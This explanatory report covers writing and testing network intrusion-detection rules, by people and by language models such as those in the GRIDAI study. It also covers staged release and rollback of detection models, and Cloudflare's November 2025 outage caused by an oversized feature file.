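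One task was to detect a web server revealing its settings through a page called phpinfo. A weak rule looked for "/phpinfo." in the visitor's request. It missed disguised addresses and renamed pages, and it flagged failed attempts. Its F1 score was 0.56. A better rule looked for the page's title in the server's reply, which shows that the server revealed its settings. This rule scored a perfect 1.0.

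The participants wrote 3,146 valid rules. Their average recall ranged from 0.37 to 0.52 on the three main tasks and was 0.98 on an easy warm-up task. The warm-up raised their overall average to 0.59, not far below the 0.65 of three experts from a commercial SOC.

Only about half of the participants kept working on a rule after it had passed the visible tests, and most of them didn't consistently improve its results on the hidden tests. Some changes made the rules worse. Prior experience had no significant effect, but the study included too few experts to be strong evidence that expertise doesn't matter. Participants struggled to anticipate variations they couldn't see, so a SOC can help by giving rule writers several versions of an attack and harmless traffic from different networks. The first version of a rule matters a great deal because most rules are never updated, according to earlier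 research that Teuwen and colleagues cite.

### Rules drafted by language models

Language models can write rules much faster than people, but someone still has to check whether the rules work. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave 27 open-weight models descriptions of networks and their known flaws, and asked them to write rules for Snort, a detector similar to Suricata. Snort accepted 1,863 of the 2,871 candidate rules. The larger models did better, and models with fewer than four billion parameters produced no valid rules.

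Ten people, including researchers and engineers, then judged a selection of rules from DeepSeek-R1 70B, a model from early 2025. They rated only 37.5% positively, even though the study team had already filtered out rules with invented content. One rule was written to detect file-sharing traffic, but its alert message described password guessing on remote logins. Participants thought several others were so general that ordinary traffic would trigger them. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust in a system that deployed its own rules at 2.0, and the need for a person to review the rules at 4.3.

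Only four of the ten participants had at least three years' experience with a detector. Of those four participants' 16 judgments, 11 were negative, so the full group may have been too lenient. The models are also well behind the best of 2026. The study measures participants' opinions of the rules, which may not match how many attacks the rules would catch. One experienced participant wanted the software to show how each rule performed on recorded attacks.

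Li, Duan and colleagues (2025) built that kind of test into GRIDAI, a system that writes and repairs Suricata rules without a human reviewer. For each new attack, a language model decides whether an existing rule covers a similar one. If so, the system revises that rule and tests it on both the new attack and a stored example of the old one. It accepts the revision only if the rule catches both.

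On traffic from a cyber-defence exercise, the finished rules caught 206 of 216 attacks and raised no alarms on more than 18,000 harmless samples.

| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.4% | 0% |
| Without running the rules | 72.2% | 0.1% |
| Without stored examples of old attacks | 86.6% | 0.9% |
| Without repairing existing rules | 94.4% | 1.4% |

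The researchers used a public set of rules to pick out the attacks, so people had already written a rule for every attack in the test. The language model may have seen those rules in its training data. The results are therefore better evidence for testing every draft than for letting the system handle new attacks alone. Even with zero false alarms in 18,000 samples, the true rate could still be about one in 6,000. Reviewers should see such test results beside each drafted rule, because reading a rule may reveal a wrong port but is a poor way to estimate what share of attacks it catches.

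### Checks before and during release

Teuwen and colleagues cite advice to test a new rule on known examples, then on past harmless traffic, and finally in a staged release. A similar sequence suits a retrained model, a new threshold or an exception.

1. Replay old attacks and harmless traffic through both the old and new versions.
2. Compare both kinds of error for each group of users, devices and attacks.
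3. Run the versions in parallel on live traffic, but let only the old one make decisions.
4. Release the new version to a small share of traffic, then gradually to more.
5. Keep the old version ready for a rollback, meaning a return to it.

In the replay, reviewers should look at which attacks the new version misses that the old one caught, as well as at the totals. If the old version catches 450 of 500 attacks and the new one catches 460, the new version could be catching 35 attacks that the old one missed and missing 25 that the old one caught. The standard error of the difference would then be about √(35 + 25), or 7.7, so the gain of ten could be due to chance. The 25 new misses may also have a common cause, such as a feature that engineers removed.

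A correction might also lower the overall false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.4% but raise the rate for a group that sends 1% of the traffic from 0.5% to 2%.

When the original and corrected versions of the model run in parallel, reviewers can concentrate on the flows where the two versions disagree. If there are 3,000 such flows out of 10 million, reviewers can judge a random sample of those 3,000. This won't reveal attacks that both versions miss.

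Staged release is good at catching sudden increases in blocking. Suppose a website receives a million requests an hour, the old model blocks 0.1% of them, and a faulty new one blocks 0.2%. If the new model handles 1% of requests, it will block about 20 an hour instead of ten. At the old model's rate, 20 or more blocks would occur by chance in only about 0.3% of hours, so the team could notice the problem within an hour. Missed attacks are much harder to detect at this stage. On a network with 100 attacks a day, a model handling 1% of traffic would receive only about one a day, so the team has to rely on replayed and planted attacks.

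A rollback must restore everything that affects the decision, including the threshold, exceptions and list of features. Engineers should also check that the old model still runs on today's data. Rolling back removes any protection the new version added, so the team may need a temporary rule for a recent attack.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 shows why these checks should also cover the files a model reads. According to the company's same-day post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025), its bot-detection model reads a list of features from a file. Software regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on the network so that the model can respond quickly to new bots.

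At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that built the model's feature file then began returning duplicate rows, because it did not exclude a second copy of the same tables. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that handled web traffic had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed. From about 11:20, visitors to many websites saw error pages.

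Cloudflare's responders first suspected a huge attack intended to overwhelm the network, partly because there had recently been a series of very large attacks. The network also kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because engineers were updating the database gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence, leading some of the team to think that somebody was attacking both.

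Responders first investigated one symptom, trouble in a storage service, and tried to repair that. Outside monitoring described in ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that sites were returning server errors, which pointed to a failure in processing requests rather than in network connections. These errors couldn't rule out an attack, because overloaded servers can return them too.

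Responders began a manual investigation at 11:32 but were not confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 an earlier file had restored most traffic. All services were working normally by 17:06. Finding the cause took about two hours, compared with less than one hour to replace the file. With a record of recent changes beside the error graphs, responders might have looked at the 11:05 change sooner.

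A staged release, which sends each new file to a few machines first, would probably have contained the crash. Errors would have risen on those machines while the rest of the network kept working, and software could have restored the previous file. Every new file would have needed this check, because a bad file could follow a good one five minutes later. Counting the features in each file before release would have been even simpler.

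Monitoring errors alone wouldn't have caught every problem. On Cloudflare's older traffic software, the same file caused no crash, but every request received a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real people. To catch this, the release check would have had to compare the distribution of scores before and after the change.

Cloudflare already released software in stages, but not configuration changes such as the feature file. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that new software went first to employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. Configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds. On 5 December, another such change disrupted 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. The company then promised staged releases and automatic rollback for configuration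 as well. *Code Orange* (2026) reports that this work was complete by May and included a new tool, Snapstone, for safer configuration changes.

Reviewers may miss unequal errors if a rollout starts with employees and free customers. Employees may use similar devices and networks, so their traffic can reveal a crash but may not reveal that a model blocks people behind shared IP addresses. Including a random sample of all users in an early stage would make such errors easier to find.

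Cloudflare also concluded that its software should have fallen back on safe default settings, or let traffic through if the bot module failed. Letting traffic through preserves access for real visitors but admits bots until somebody repairs the model. A news site might reasonably accept that risk, while a bank might prefer to require an extra login check.
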